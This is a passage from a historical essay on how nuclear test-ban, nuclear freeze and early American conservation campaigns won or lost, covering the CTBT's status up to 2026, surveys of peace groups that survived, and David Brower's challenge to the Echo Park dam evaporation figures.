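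The seismologists found that the stations had very little background noise and picked up high-frequency vibrations clearly, which improved the prospects of detecting small explosions. The political effect was probably greater. Since 1958 American officials had complained that the Soviet Union would not let foreigners monitor its territory, and now a private organisation had persuaded it to allow this. But the stations did not settle the technical argument, because they could not show that a network would detect a small, deliberately muffled explosion. The Soviet government also made the Americans switch them off when it resumed testing in February 1987.

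The experiment helped members of Congress who wanted a ban. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests, but it dropped the measure that October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 the Senate finally approved the 150-kiloton limit.

### How Congress stopped American tests in 1992

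Small groups kept campaigning against underground tests after the largest anti-nuclear protests of the 1980s ended. Members of American Peace Test repeatedly walked onto the Nevada test site to be arrested. In Kazakhstan, a radioactive leak from a test in February 1989 led the poet Olzhas Suleimenov to found a mass movement, Nevada-Semipalatinsk, named after the American and Soviet test sites. Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019) describes how Soviet testing moved to the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, where international protests helped limit it to one more explosion, on 24 October 1990. The Semipalatinsk site closed in 1991.

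Gorbachev announced another halt to testing in October 1991, shortly before the Soviet Union broke up, and Boris Yeltsin extended it for Russia. France also stopped testing in 1992, apparently to the surprise of its military. American supporters of testing could no longer argue that the other side was still doing so. Democrats and Republicans in Congress introduced a bill for a one-year halt. In June 1992 the House approved a version proposed by Mike Kopetski, an Oregon Democrat, by 237 to 167, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium*.

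The Senate's version came from Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, and the Democrats James Exon and George Mitchell. It proposed a nine-month halt, followed by up to 15 tests to check the safety and reliability of existing weapons, and an end to all American tests after September 1996 unless Russia or its neighbours tested again. Allowing the 15 tests made the measure easier for cautious senators to support. It passed on 3 August by 68 to 26. The Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* reported that 17 Republicans had voted for it despite President George H. W. Bush's threat to veto it.

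Hatfield's measure was attached to a spending bill that also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, Bush's home state. Bush, who was running for re-election, reluctantly signed the bill on 2 October. After the Senate vote, Aaron Tovish, whose organisation of legislators had spent years trying to extend the 1963 treaty to all tests, told Spencer (1992) in an interview for *Test Ban?*, "It's the beginning of the end for nuclear testing!" The United States had already carried out its last test, in September, and did not carry out any of the 15 more that the law allowed.

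In an essay for the Kroc Institute, David Cortright credits the 1992 halt to US nuclear testing to a long campaign begun by American Peace Test. Cortright led the anti-nuclear group SANE for much of the 1980s, so he had a stake in crediting the campaign. The campaign was already under way in 1986, when the House tried and failed to stop testing. By 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia had stopped testing, which probably explains why the later attempt succeeded. But the opportunity might have passed without a law, because Bush wanted to keep testing. The campaigners and their allies in Congress had a bill ready that he could not easily veto.

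### The complete ban and the Senate vote of 1999

President Clinton extended the halt in 1993, and negotiators in Geneva began work on a complete ban the following year. To win over the American weapons laboratories, he promised them generous funding to maintain the weapons using computer simulations and experiments that did not produce a nuclear chain reaction. France resumed testing in the Pacific in 1995, but protests and boycotts around the world persuaded it to end the tests early. India then blocked the treaty in Geneva, so supporters of the ban took it to the UN General Assembly, which endorsed it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

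The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Clinton signed it with the pen Kennedy had used in 1963 and called it "the longest-sought, hardest-fought prize in arms control history", as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts. But the treaty takes effect only after 44 named countries with nuclear technology have ratified it. The negotiators set this condition to make sure that India, Pakistan and Israel joined, but in practice it gave each of the 44 governments a veto.

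In the United States, ratification needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired its foreign relations committee, refused for two years to hold hearings. Democrats publicly demanded a vote, and in the autumn of 1999 the Republican leaders suddenly agreed to hold one within days. They had already counted enough opponents to defeat the treaty. When Democrats realised this, they tried to postpone the vote, and 62 senators signed a letter asking for a delay, but a few opponents would not agree. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes for and 51 against.

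Opponents argued that the United States might one day need tests to modernise its weapons or keep them reliable, and that other countries could cheat at low yields without being caught. Polls had found that about four in five Americans supported the treaty, but few cared enough to punish a senator for voting against it. Its supporters had demanded a vote before they knew whether they could win. The defeat still mattered a decade later. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification, but Republicans gained six Senate seats in 2010 and he put his effort into another arms treaty.

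### Threats to resume testing

By September 2026, 188 countries had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it. Nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to take effect are still missing: those of the United States, Russia, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position.

The treaty's monitoring network operates even though the treaty is not in force. CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs it, says that 307 of the 337 planned facilities are working and that they can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. That is a tenth of the detection limit the experts hoped for in 1958. But the organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect, so the governments that have not ratified it are also blocking the best check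 on cheating.

In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. The following February American officials accused China of having secretly tested a weapon on 22 June 2020 near its old test site at Lop Nur, and of muffling it by decoupling, a technique American physicists had described in 1959. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that China denied the accusation. The monitoring network had recorded two tremors 12 seconds apart that day, but they were far too small for the organisation to identify their cause. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* adds that they were more than 100 kilometres from the edge of the test site.

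Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that month that the United States was ready to match the alleged tests (Tandon 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider 2026) defends the policy on the ground that Russia and China have been breaking their own promises not to test. If the accusations are true, the United States is observing a stricter rule than its rivals, but nobody outside the government has confirmed them. Rivals might also learn more from a new round of tests than the United States would, because it has already carried out more than any other country.

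Russia has also kept open the option of testing. In September 2026 its foreign ministry repeated President Putin's statement that Russia would respond if the United States or another party to the treaty tested first. *Ульянов* (Kashevarova, 2026) reported on 15 November that Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative in Vienna, still favoured keeping the moratorium but thought it too optimistic to rule out a return to testing. Ulyanov denied that Russia or China had tested in secret.

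The United States had not resumed explosive nuclear tests by then. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) estimates that preparing the Nevada site for one could take 18 months or more. Nevada's politicians oppose a new test, and one of them, Representative Dina Titus, has introduced a bill to forbid it. On 30 September 2026, the agency responsible for American warheads set off ordinary chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

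Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, recalls in his speech *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that in 2005 the association and other experts urged the nuclear powers to address the cheating problem by adopting measures at their test sites that would reassure one another. Some governments called this premature. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear warhead agency, similarly suggested that the United States, Russia and China could bring radiation detectors to one another's experiments and check that no chain reaction took place. By October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026).

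## The nuclear freeze and the groups it left behind

In 1980 the American defence analyst Randall Forsberg wrote a short appeal asking the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. Both countries would stop together, and each could check that the other had done so. A freeze would not have removed any existing warheads, but Forsberg saw it as a first step towards cuts, and volunteers could explain it on a doorstep.

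Opponents objected that an early freeze would leave the Soviet Union ahead in Europe, because it had already deployed new missiles aimed at western Europe and NATO's answering missiles were not due until 1983. The Reagan administration argued that Soviet leaders would have no reason to negotiate cuts once the Americans had stopped building. Checking that factories had stopped making warheads would also have been much harder than counting missile silos. Supporters replied that the two arsenals were roughly equal overall, and that the next generation of missiles, accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, would make any crisis more dangerous.

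The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) makes the broader criticism that disarmament campaigns are much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships. Freeze campaigners partly met this objection by insisting that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop, but they could vote out only the US government.

### From 59 towns to the House of Representatives

The campaign's first success came in western Massachusetts in November 1980. Randy Kehler, who had resisted the draft during the Vietnam War, led the effort there to put the freeze on local ballots. It passed in 59 of 62 towns on the day Reagan won the presidency. Activists elsewhere copied the idea, and Kehler became the national campaign's first coordinator in 1981. The plan was to win over towns, then states, then Congress.

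The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign grew to about 1,800 chapters, roughly ten times as many as SANE had during its campaign against nuclear testing. Kleidman puts the number of local volunteers at 45,000 to 72,000. That is 25 to 40 people per chapter, so the figure is probably an estimate based on typical chapter sizes and not a count.

In June 1982 nearly a million people gathered in New York's Central Park. Ten states and dozens of cities voted on the freeze that year. According to an essay from the University of Notre Dame, more than 18 million people voted, 60 per cent of them in favour. Every state except Arizona approved the freeze, but none of the votes bound the federal government.

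The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 to 202 in August 1982, then passed one by 278 to 149 the following May. Truthout's *Reviving the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* calls the second vote an overwhelming victory, but the resolution was non-binding, and the House had added an amendment that would end the freeze unless arms cuts followed. Three weeks later the House voted to release money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate set the freeze aside that October by 58 to 40.

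### What paid staff did to volunteers

The national office eventually had 25 paid staff and $1.3 million a year, and state and local chapters hired the equivalent of another 55 full-time staff. Sociologists disagree about whether paid professionals are good for a movement like this. Some think paid leaders become cautious to protect their organisation and their careers, and so drive volunteers away. Others think professionals do work that volunteers cannot or will not do, or that they recruit and train more volunteers.

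Kleidman, who had been active in the freeze, compared it with SANE and the Emergency Peace Campaign of the 1930s and found all of these effects in each campaign. The Emergency Peace Campaign discouraged volunteers from the start. Its pacifist founders feared creating a rival to their own groups, so they kept control and closed it before its planned two years were up. SANE's staff were friendlier to local chapters but drove many people out with the purge of 1960. In all three campaigns, staff took over much of the research, publicity and lobbying.

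The freeze's staff did the most to help volunteers. Kehler's ballot campaigns gave people a task they could finish in their own town, and winning encouraged them to take on another. Chapters paid no compulsory dues and could adapt the message to local conditions. The national office employed two travelling organisers and two field coordinators, and ran workshops on political skills. After leading Democrats took up the freeze, however, the office shifted money and time from the chapters to Congress.

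Older peace groups were no better equipped to run such a campaign themselves than in SANE's time. The Fellowship of Reconciliation, a pacifist group, had survived since the First World War with a few paid staff and a small circle of committed volunteers. The freeze's local activists, like SANE's, demanded and got more power than the founders had planned to give them. The older groups set up a separate organisation for each large campaign partly because newcomers were difficult to absorb.

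The new organisations, by contrast, could recruit thousands of people but could not keep them after political defeats. The freeze's national office had let chapters grow without asking much of them, and it could not make them fund it when outside money ran out. Kleidman's comparison covers only three campaigns, all of which grew quickly, so it cannot show whether a different structure would have kept more people.

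### After Reagan's re-election

Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, supported the freeze and lost 49 states to Reagan. Many voters had supported both Reagan and the freeze, so the result was not a clear verdict on nuclear policy, but it ended the hope of a friendlier president. Foundations and large donors withdrew their money, and the campaign's national office cut its help to local groups. The campaign merged with SANE in 1987, and the combined organisation took the name Peace Action in 1993.

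Critics within the movement blamed its leaders. Pam Solo, a senior member of the freeze's staff, later described power struggles, poor coordination and too many activities with too little direction. Kleidman cites Solo and Meyer for the view that the national leaders let politicians take over the issue, which left volunteers with less to do.

The decline could support either explanation of why mass concern fades. Campaigners had suffered a discouraging defeat, as Downs's account requires. But in January 1985, two months after the election, the American and Soviet governments agreed to resume arms talks, which Meyer would expect to make protest seem less urgent. The two events came too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

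The wider peace movement lost participants in the late 1980s, but not groups. Kleidman cites an estimate that as many as 10 million people in 6,000 groups took part in the mid-1980s. By the end of the decade there were half a million activists in 7,500 groups. The earlier figure probably includes many people who only attended a rally, so the fall in committed activists was smaller than it looks. Many local freeze chapters remained strong after the national office declined, and some grew.

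### Reagan's turn to arms control

When Reagan took office in 1981, he opposed the most recent arms treaty with the Soviet Union, and some of his officials talked about how to survive or win a nuclear war. In December 1987 he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that abolished a class of missiles. Truthout credits the freeze movement and protests abroad with forcing this reversal, and even with ending the Cold War.

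The change in Reagan's language is the easiest part to connect with the campaign. In April 1982, a month after senators introduced a freeze resolution, he said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. He told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you." But he had not joined their cause, and that November he claimed that foreign agents had helped instigate the movement.

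In May 1982 Reagan also proposed negotiations to cut long-range nuclear missiles, and they began in Geneva the following month. Meyer regards this return to arms control as a response to the movement. The talks would be fairly hard to explain without the movement, because Reagan had been in no hurry to hold them during his first year. The separate talks on missiles in Europe are weaker evidence of its influence, because NATO had offered them in 1979 and they opened in November 1981, before any state had voted on the freeze.

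Campaigners also had some influence through Congress. In 1983 several Democrats who had voted for the freeze agreed to fund the MX missile in return for a more flexible American position in the talks. Two years later Congress capped the number of MX missiles at 50, half what Reagan wanted. Reagan was also thinking about the politics. In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might visit the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons.

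It is harder to credit the movement with the treaties. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in late 1983, and the two sides signed nothing until after Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. The 1987 treaty was close to what Reagan had proposed in 1981, and by the time he signed it the freeze campaign no longer existed as a separate organisation. Reagan's defenders argue that his military build-up pushed the Soviet Union to negotiate. Reagan himself disliked nuclear weapons, and he seems to have been alarmed by a war scare in November 1983, when some Soviet officials may have mistaken a NATO exercise for preparations for an attack. Meyer suggests a more indirect connection, in which the return to arms control gave Gorbachev room to continue his reforms.

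A researcher who has taken part in protests against AI estimates that anti-nuclear protests raised the chance of Reagan's move towards a freeze by 20 to 40 percentage points, and the chance of the later treaties by 5 to 15. If Reagan had a 50 per cent chance of changing course without any protests, for example, they would have raised it to between 70 and 90 per cent.

These figures are rough guesses. The researcher spent only a few hours on each historical case and warned that important factors might be missing. The first version also overstated the protests' effect by wrongly assuming that because Reagan did change course, he was certain to do so once the protests had happened. After a reader pointed out the error, the researcher changed the definition to compare the chances of Reagan changing course with and without protest. Both chances still have to be guessed, because nobody can observe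 what would have happened without the freeze movement.

Reagan's "move towards a freeze" is also an unclear phrase, since he never accepted one. The range of 20 to 40 points may be too low if the phrase means softer language, and is harder to defend if it means a lasting change in weapons policy. The estimate is most useful for its ranking, which puts the effect on Reagan well above the effect on the treaties, and the dates support that ranking.

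Participants have made more modest claims. ZNetwork's *It was the summer* quotes Kehler as saying that governments and the public were far more hostile to nuclear weapons than they would have been without the freeze. Meyer (2026) calls the outcome "both less and more than what most activists imagined possible" in *Froze and reversed the arms race*.

### Counting the survivors

Two surveys recorded what happened to ordinary peace groups after the freeze campaign peaked, while most histories of the freeze follow its national leaders. *American Peace Movement Organizations* (Colwell and Bond, 1994) describes how researchers chose the groups to survey. They started with a 1987 directory of about 7,700 groups, down from 8,800 a year earlier, so the movement was already shrinking. In 1988 they wrote to all 492 eligible groups with budgets of at least $30,000 and to 346 others, a random 5 per cent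 of the rest. They left out foundations, research institutes and businesses.

Many of these groups were founded as the freeze movement grew. Of the groups that replied, 47 per cent of the larger ones and 67 per cent of the smaller ones dated from 1980 or later. A separate check found few important differences between the groups that replied and those that did not.

In 1992 the researchers went back to the 411 groups that had answered. They confirmed that 57 had closed or stopped working on peace, and presumed the same of 33 more that they could not reach by telephone or post, for a total of 90 groups, or 22 per cent, in four years. They sent the other 321 the full questionnaire, then a one-page version when replies came in slowly, and eventually heard from 246, or 77 per cent.

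| | Larger groups | Smaller groups |
|---|---|---|
| Groups reached in 1988 | 486 | 325 |
| Replies in 1988 | 272 (56%) | 139 (43%) |
| Closed or presumed closed by 1992 | 39 (14%) | 51 (37%) |
| Replies from the remaining groups in 1992 | 182 of 233 (78%) | 64 of 88 (73%) |
| Median yearly spending, 1988 | $85,000 | $6,250 |
| Median yearly spending, 1992 | $110,700 | $2,800 |
| Median membership, 1988 | 1,500 | 63 |
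| Median membership, 1992 | 1,000 | 45 |

The overall death rate of 22 per cent is too low for the movement as a whole, because larger groups made up two-thirds of the sample but only about 6 per cent of the directory. Weighting each size of group by its share of the directory gives a rate of about 35 per cent. This assumes that the groups that replied in 1988 were typical. If struggling groups were less likely to fill in a long questionnaire, the true rate was higher. But some of the 33 groups presumed dead may only have moved, which would lower the rate.

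Inflation accounts for most of the larger groups' apparent financial growth. At 5 per cent a year, $85,000 in 1988 was worth about $103,000 in 1992. The 1992 survey also covered only groups that had survived. If the poorest of the larger groups were the most likely to close, the median would have risen even if no group had gained a dollar. Fewer groups also reported their spending in 1992. The other figures point to decline, since median membership fell by a third and the share of groups with paid staff fell from 93 to 83 per cent.

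The same bias makes the decline among the smaller groups look milder. Their median spending fell by more than half, before adjusting for inflation, even though the figures left out groups that had closed.

The freeze's collapse cannot explain all of this. The Berlin Wall fell in 1989 and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, so many people reasonably thought nuclear war had become less likely. The surveys therefore show what happened to peace groups when the danger seemed to recede. A group whose members still feel threatened might lose fewer of them.

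### Which groups closed

Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo, who worked on the surveys, compared the groups that disappeared with those that lasted. According to Colwell and Bond's summary of their results, small, young groups and those with little public legitimacy were more likely to close, but the risks varied by type of group.

Small local and regional groups tended to close when they lacked a basic level of organisation and money. Small groups in general rarely had a clear structure or a plan for raising funds. For larger local and regional groups, survival depended more on how they acted and how legitimate they seemed. National groups did better when they worked on a broad range of peace issues and avoided public ties that could discredit them.

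These results are associations, so they do not prove that a small group could have survived by writing a constitution and appointing a treasurer. Groups that did such work may have had more committed members to begin with. The benefit of a broad focus for national groups is easier to explain, because a group that worked only on the Soviet-American arms race lost much of its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed.

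A group that closes has not necessarily failed. Colwell and Bond discuss Suzanne Staggenborg's study of two Chicago women's groups. The more centralised one lasted and won specific policy changes, but it narrowed its goals and found it harder to adopt new tactics. The looser one developed new tactics and put more issues on the agenda. A movement made up only of groups designed to last might therefore survive but have fewer new ideas.

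Even well-run groups had trouble raising money. In 1992, nearly two-thirds of the larger groups that answered a question about income received foundation grants, compared with about a sixth of the smaller ones. *Professionals, Homemakers, and Moral Witnesses* (2025), a study of grants to the movement against nuclear weapons, finds that foundations have typically given money after windows of opportunity, not before. If so, groups have to get through the quiet years on small gifts from existing supporters.

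### Speaking to the people who stayed

Groups that depend on committed supporters have good reason to tell them what they want to hear. The surveys also gave rise to the idea of retention framing. *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, by Marullo and two colleagues (1996), compared how peace groups explained their cause in 1988 and 1992. Colwell and Bond's summary of this work reports that the groups moved away from proposals for the two superpowers, such as the freeze, towards international institutions and the ways countries depend on one another. Their explanations became broader and more radical.

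A freeze campaigner in 1982 could ask a stranger to support stopping the production of nuclear weapons. Ten years later, the same campaigner might have argued that peace required a stronger United Nations, less military spending, social justice and protection of the environment. An experienced activist may find the second message more convincing because it explains how several problems are connected, but a stranger has to agree with much more before joining.

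Some of this change was a sensible response to the end of the Soviet Union, since the freeze was meant to be an agreement between two superpowers. Some of it may also reflect which groups survived to answer the second survey. If national groups with a broad focus were more likely to survive, the average group would have had a broader message in 1992 even if no group had changed its message.

Evidence from individual groups suggests that deliberate choices mattered too. *Issue status and social movement organization maintenance*, Michael Smith's study of newsletters and press coverage from 1981 to 1992, found that membership of SANE/Freeze, as the merged organisation was called, rose and fell with the prominence of nuclear weapons in the news. To keep going, SANE/Freeze and Bread for the World, a campaign against hunger, both linked their original causes to issues that were getting more attention.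 This helped, but it tended to change what the groups stood for. The name Peace Action, which mentions neither nuclear weapons nor a freeze, fits this pattern.

Another study suggests that newcomers and veterans do respond to different arguments. *Recruiting or Retaining* surveyed people at three demonstrations in 2004, during the Iraq War. It found that those with less experience of activism tended to find it more persuasive when women opposed war as mothers, while those with more experience preferred arguments about women's equality. This doesn't show that either argument caused anyone to join or stay, and everyone surveyed was already at a demonstration.

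Campaigners who broaden their message therefore face a trade-off. National peace groups with a broad focus were more likely to survive, but the simple demand for a freeze had brought in far more people. A group could keep a broad programme for its members and make a single demand to the public, but the surveys did not test whether this works.

Heaney describes the American movement against nuclear weapons as mostly in abeyance since the end of the Cold War. But the movement could still change policy after it shrank. In 1992, the year of the second survey, in which so many groups had closed or had smaller budgets, campaigners and their allies in Congress won the law that stopped American nuclear tests.

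## Early American environmentalists, 1913 to 1970

In December 1913 Congress allowed San Francisco to dam Hetch Hetchy, a valley in Yosemite National Park, and water has covered the valley floor since 1923. The Sierra Club, a Californian hiking and conservation society, had led the opposition and never reversed the decision. But in the 1950s it helped stop two dams in another protected area, and in 1964 Congress passed a wilderness law that the club's allies had promoted for eight years. Campaigners against air pollution, who were mostly different people, did not get a strong national law until 1970.

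### What the dam's opponents argued

San Francisco depended on a private water company and wanted its own supply. The Interior Department refused the city's requests for Hetch Hetchy three times before agreeing in 1908, two years after an earthquake and fire destroyed much of San Francisco. According to Gray's *National Park Service Act (1916)*, the dam's supporters included progressives who wanted cities to own their water and electricity. Gifford Pinchot, the former head of the Forest Service, told Congress that a reservoir would serve "the greatest good for the greatest number".

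The naturalist John Muir, the club's president, replied that the city could get water elsewhere, though he conceded in *A National Debate* (1908) that other sources would probably cost somewhat more. In a statement republished by the Museum of the City of San Francisco, opponents said they would give up even Yosemite Valley if the city had no other adequate supply. They also warned that a dam in one national park would set a precedent for the rest.

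The concession about cost weakened the case against the dam. In February 1913 army engineers reported that other water sources were good enough, but that Hetch Hetchy would be about $20 million cheaper. Congress therefore had to decide whether an unspoiled valley was worth $20 million, and most members who voted thought it was not. The bill passed the House by 183 to 43 and the Senate by 43 to 25.

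The club was also divided, because some of its directors supported the city. In 1909 another director, William Colby, set up a separate Society for the Preservation of National Parks to fight the dam. Club members voted 581 to 161 for preservation in 1910, according to the National Park Service's *The Hetch Hetchy Timeline*.

### How the defeat helped create a parks agency

Muir predicted that "compensating good in some form must surely come" from the loss. Bunting (2015), writing as head of a parks advocacy group, says this good was the National Park Service, which Congress created in August 1916. The Library of Congress (2022) also credits public disapproval of the dam for the agency's creation, while the National Archives' *Hetch Hetchy Environmental Debates* suggests only that the defeat "helped justify" it.

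The more cautious version fits the dates better, because the threat to the valley spurred the campaign for a parks agency before the fight over the dam was decided. National Parks Traveler traces the main campaign to 1910, when J. Horace McFarland, a horticulturalist who had already lobbied for an agency, stepped up his efforts because the proposed dam alarmed him. Bills failed repeatedly over the next few years, partly because the Forest Service opposed them.

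After the defeat, some of the dam's supporters helped create the agency. Franklin Lane, who had argued San Francisco's case as its attorney, backed the plan as Interior Secretary. Representative William Kent, another supporter of the dam, introduced the bill that became law. John Raker, who had sponsored the dam bill, also promoted a parks bill. Horace Albright, who worked on the campaign, recalled that Raker felt bad about Hetch Hetchy and "hoped he could redeem himself", according to E&E News.

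Guilt may have helped, but these men also gave up little by supporting a parks agency, since San Francisco kept its dam. The 1916 law required the agency to leave the parks "unimpaired" for future generations. Congress could still authorise another dam in a park, but campaigners could now accuse it of breaking its own promise.

### Hiking trips and a forester's legacy

The Sierra Club survived the next four decades partly because members enjoyed belonging to it. Colby had led its first summer outing in 1901, acting on Muir's theory that people who had enjoyed the mountains would want to protect them. By 1954 the club offered 23 wilderness trips a year. People who joined for the trips had a reason to keep paying dues even when there was no dam to fight. Few members of nuclear freeze groups had a similar reason to stay after 1984.

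The club stayed small and somewhat exclusive. In November 1953 it had 7,884 members, and new ones needed a sponsor. Its directors wondered whether growth of 8.7 per cent a year was too fast for newcomers to fit in. In late 1954, 45 years after founding the society to save Hetch Hetchy, Colby, still the club's honorary president, became a trustee of another new group, Trustees for Conservation, this time created because of tax rules. Donors could deduct gifts to the Sierra Club from their taxable income only if it did little lobbying, as its president explained in the Sierra Club Bulletin (1955). The new group gave up deductible gifts so it could lobby freely, while the club kept its members, trips and donors.

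Eight conservationists founded the Wilderness Society in 1935. It was closer to Verta Taylor's description of an abeyance structure. Robert Marshall, a wealthy forester who paid most of its early costs, wanted a small group of firm believers and wrote that "we want no straddlers". He died in 1939, aged 38, and left part of his estate to a trust for preserving wilderness. Like the National Woman's Party, the society could therefore survive without a large membership. In 1945 it hired Howard Zahniser, a government writer and editor, who worked for it until he died.

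Marshall had also worked inside the Forest Service, where he persuaded officials to set aside large areas without roads or logging. But officials could reverse these decisions. In 1954 the Forest Service proposed removing 55,620 acres from the Three Sisters area in Oregon and adding only 5,532 elsewhere along its edge. The change would eventually have opened old forest to loggers.

### Brower's arithmetic

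In June 1950 Interior Secretary Oscar Chapman approved two dams, Echo Park and Split Mountain, in Dinosaur National Monument, a remote area of river canyons in Utah and Colorado. They were part of a plan by the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal dam-building agency, to store water for the states along the upper Colorado River. Those states needed the storage because a 1922 agreement obliged them to let a large amount of water flow downstream every decade. Without reservoirs, they could not reliably do so in dry years and still use their own share.

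Chapman later had second thoughts, but his successor, Douglas McKay, revived the Echo Park dam proposal in December 1953 and recommended building the Split Mountain dam later. By then the Sierra Club had an energetic executive director, David Brower, who had spent more than a decade leading its mountain trips. The club ran boat trips through the canyons to show that the rivers were safe, and made a film of the first season. By mid-May 1954, about 6,000 people had seen the film from four of its sixteen copies alone.

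Officials defended the proposed Echo Park dam mainly by arguing that its deep canyon would lose less water to evaporation. Under Secretary Ralph Tudor told a House subcommittee that one alternative, building a taller dam than planned downstream at Glen Canyon on the Colorado, would lose 165,000 acre-feet more each year. His department estimated that a city of 600,000 people used about 100,000 acre-feet a year.

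Brower, who was not an engineer, checked this claim using Tudor's own figures. He found that Tudor had counted the extra evaporation at Glen Canyon without subtracting the 95,000 acre-feet that would be saved by not building the two Dinosaur reservoirs. Brower worked through this and other mistakes on a blackboard and told the subcommittee that he needed only ninth-grade arithmetic. *War for the Colorado River* recounts that William Dawson, a Utah congressman, asked how Tudor, if he was such a poor engineer, had made the two ends of the San Francisco Bay Bridge meet.

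Tudor admitted the largest error in March. In April an official told Richard Bradley, a physicist whose father was a Sierra Club director, about another error, of 45,000 acre-feet. Tudor admitted this error in May and ordered his staff to recalculate evaporation for every reservoir in the plan.

| Acre-feet a year | Brower, January 1954 | Interior Department, May 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra evaporation first claimed for the taller Glen Canyon dam | 165,000 | 165,000 |
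| Evaporation at the Dinosaur reservoirs | −95,000 | −95,000 |
| Further error in the calculation | −51,000 | −45,000 |
| Other corrections, including a dam 15 feet too high | About −39,000 | None |
| Result | 20,000 less than at Dinosaur | 25,000 more than at Dinosaur |

The first three of Brower's figures and his result come from his account in the March 1954 Sierra Club Bulletin, and together they imply the 39,000 for the remaining corrections. *War for the Colorado River* quotes him as telling the subcommittee that one alternative would save only 2,610 acre-feet, while storing more water. The government never accepted that any alternative would lose less water than the Dinosaur dams, but it had withdrawn 140,000 of the 165,000 acre-feet it originally claimed, or about 85 per cent.

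The underlying measurements were also poor. The US Geological Survey called the data "very meager", and as late as July 2026 the Bureau of Reclamation was starting a new study of evaporation at three upper-basin reservoirs, according to Aquafornia's *A new evaporation study launches in the Upper Colorado River Basin* (2026).

Brower's check mattered because he used the government's own numbers, so officials could not dismiss it as a rival estimate from people who disliked dams. He needed only those figures and enough confidence to question them, while the later tooth survey in St. Louis needed a laboratory and thousands of volunteers to produce independent evidence about fallout. In 1913 the dam's opponents had accepted that Hetch Hetchy was the cheapest choice and asked Congress to pay more for beauty. In 1954 dam opponents could argue that Congress might save the canyons while losing little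 or no water.

The corrections did not stop the dam immediately. On 18 May the House Interior Committee approved the project, including Echo Park, by 13 to 12. John Saylor, a Pennsylvania Republican, had tried to read Tudor's latest admission into the record, but his opponents stopped him. The bill went no further that year. In 1955 the Senate approved the dam, but House supporters could not get the project out of committee with Echo Park in it, according to *Dollars into Dust*.

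Heavy mail to Congress against the dam also counted, as did some members' objections to the project's cost and opposition from water agencies in southern California, which wanted the river's water themselves. McKay dropped Echo Park in November 1955. In April 1956, Congress authorised the rest of the project in a law stating that no dam built under it should be within a national park or monument.

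### The price at Glen Canyon

The same law authorised a dam at Glen Canyon, which had no such protection. The Sierra Club had recommended the site. In the May 1954 Sierra Club Bulletin, Brower proposed building the dam 35 feet higher than planned. The extra height would cost about $25 million, compared with about $260 million for the two dams in Dinosaur. Few of the club's members had seen Glen Canyon. Intermountain Histories' *Echo Park Dam and the Early Environmental Movement* explains that many campaigners wanted to protect national monuments, not to stop dams in general.

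The bureau's plan had included dams at both Glen Canyon and Echo Park, so the common claim that Brower traded Glen Canyon for Echo Park exaggerates his power. The campaigners gave up the chance to fight the Glen Canyon dam while their coalition was strong, and Brower regretted it for the rest of his life. As part of the bargain, Congress promised in the 1956 law to keep the new reservoir, Lake Powell, out of Rainbow Bridge National Monument, but it never paid for a barrier, and the water reached the monument in the 1970s.

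Engineers began filling Lake Powell in 1963, flooding Glen Canyon. That year the Sierra Club published Eliot Porter's photographs of the canyon as *The Place No One Knew*. In December 1965 the *Sierra Club Bulletin* printed twelve of them alongside articles against two dams planned for the Grand Canyon. Congress rejected the dams in 1968.

The club had used Hetch Hetchy in the same way. The February 1954 Sierra Club Bulletin contained a picture of the valley's "drab reservoir" to warn readers about Echo Park. San Francisco's supporters had predicted that a lake would make Hetch Hetchy more beautiful, and the backers of Echo Park were making a similar claim. Because the campaigners had lost at Hetch Hetchy, they could now show people what a dam did, and Brower could reply that the reservoir drew only a thousandth as many visitors as Yosemite Valley.

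A defeat can be useful in this way without producing some larger good. Hetch Hetchy made a good founding story partly because later campaigners could end it with a park service and some victories.

### Eight years of wilderness bills

Sandiford's *Bernard DeVoto and His Forgotten Contribution to Echo Park* describes how the fight united preservation groups for the first time in decades. Zahniser wanted to use that coalition to replace the Forest Service's revocable protection of wilderness with a law. He drafted a bill that Saylor and Senator Hubert Humphrey introduced in June 1956, two months after the Echo Park victory.

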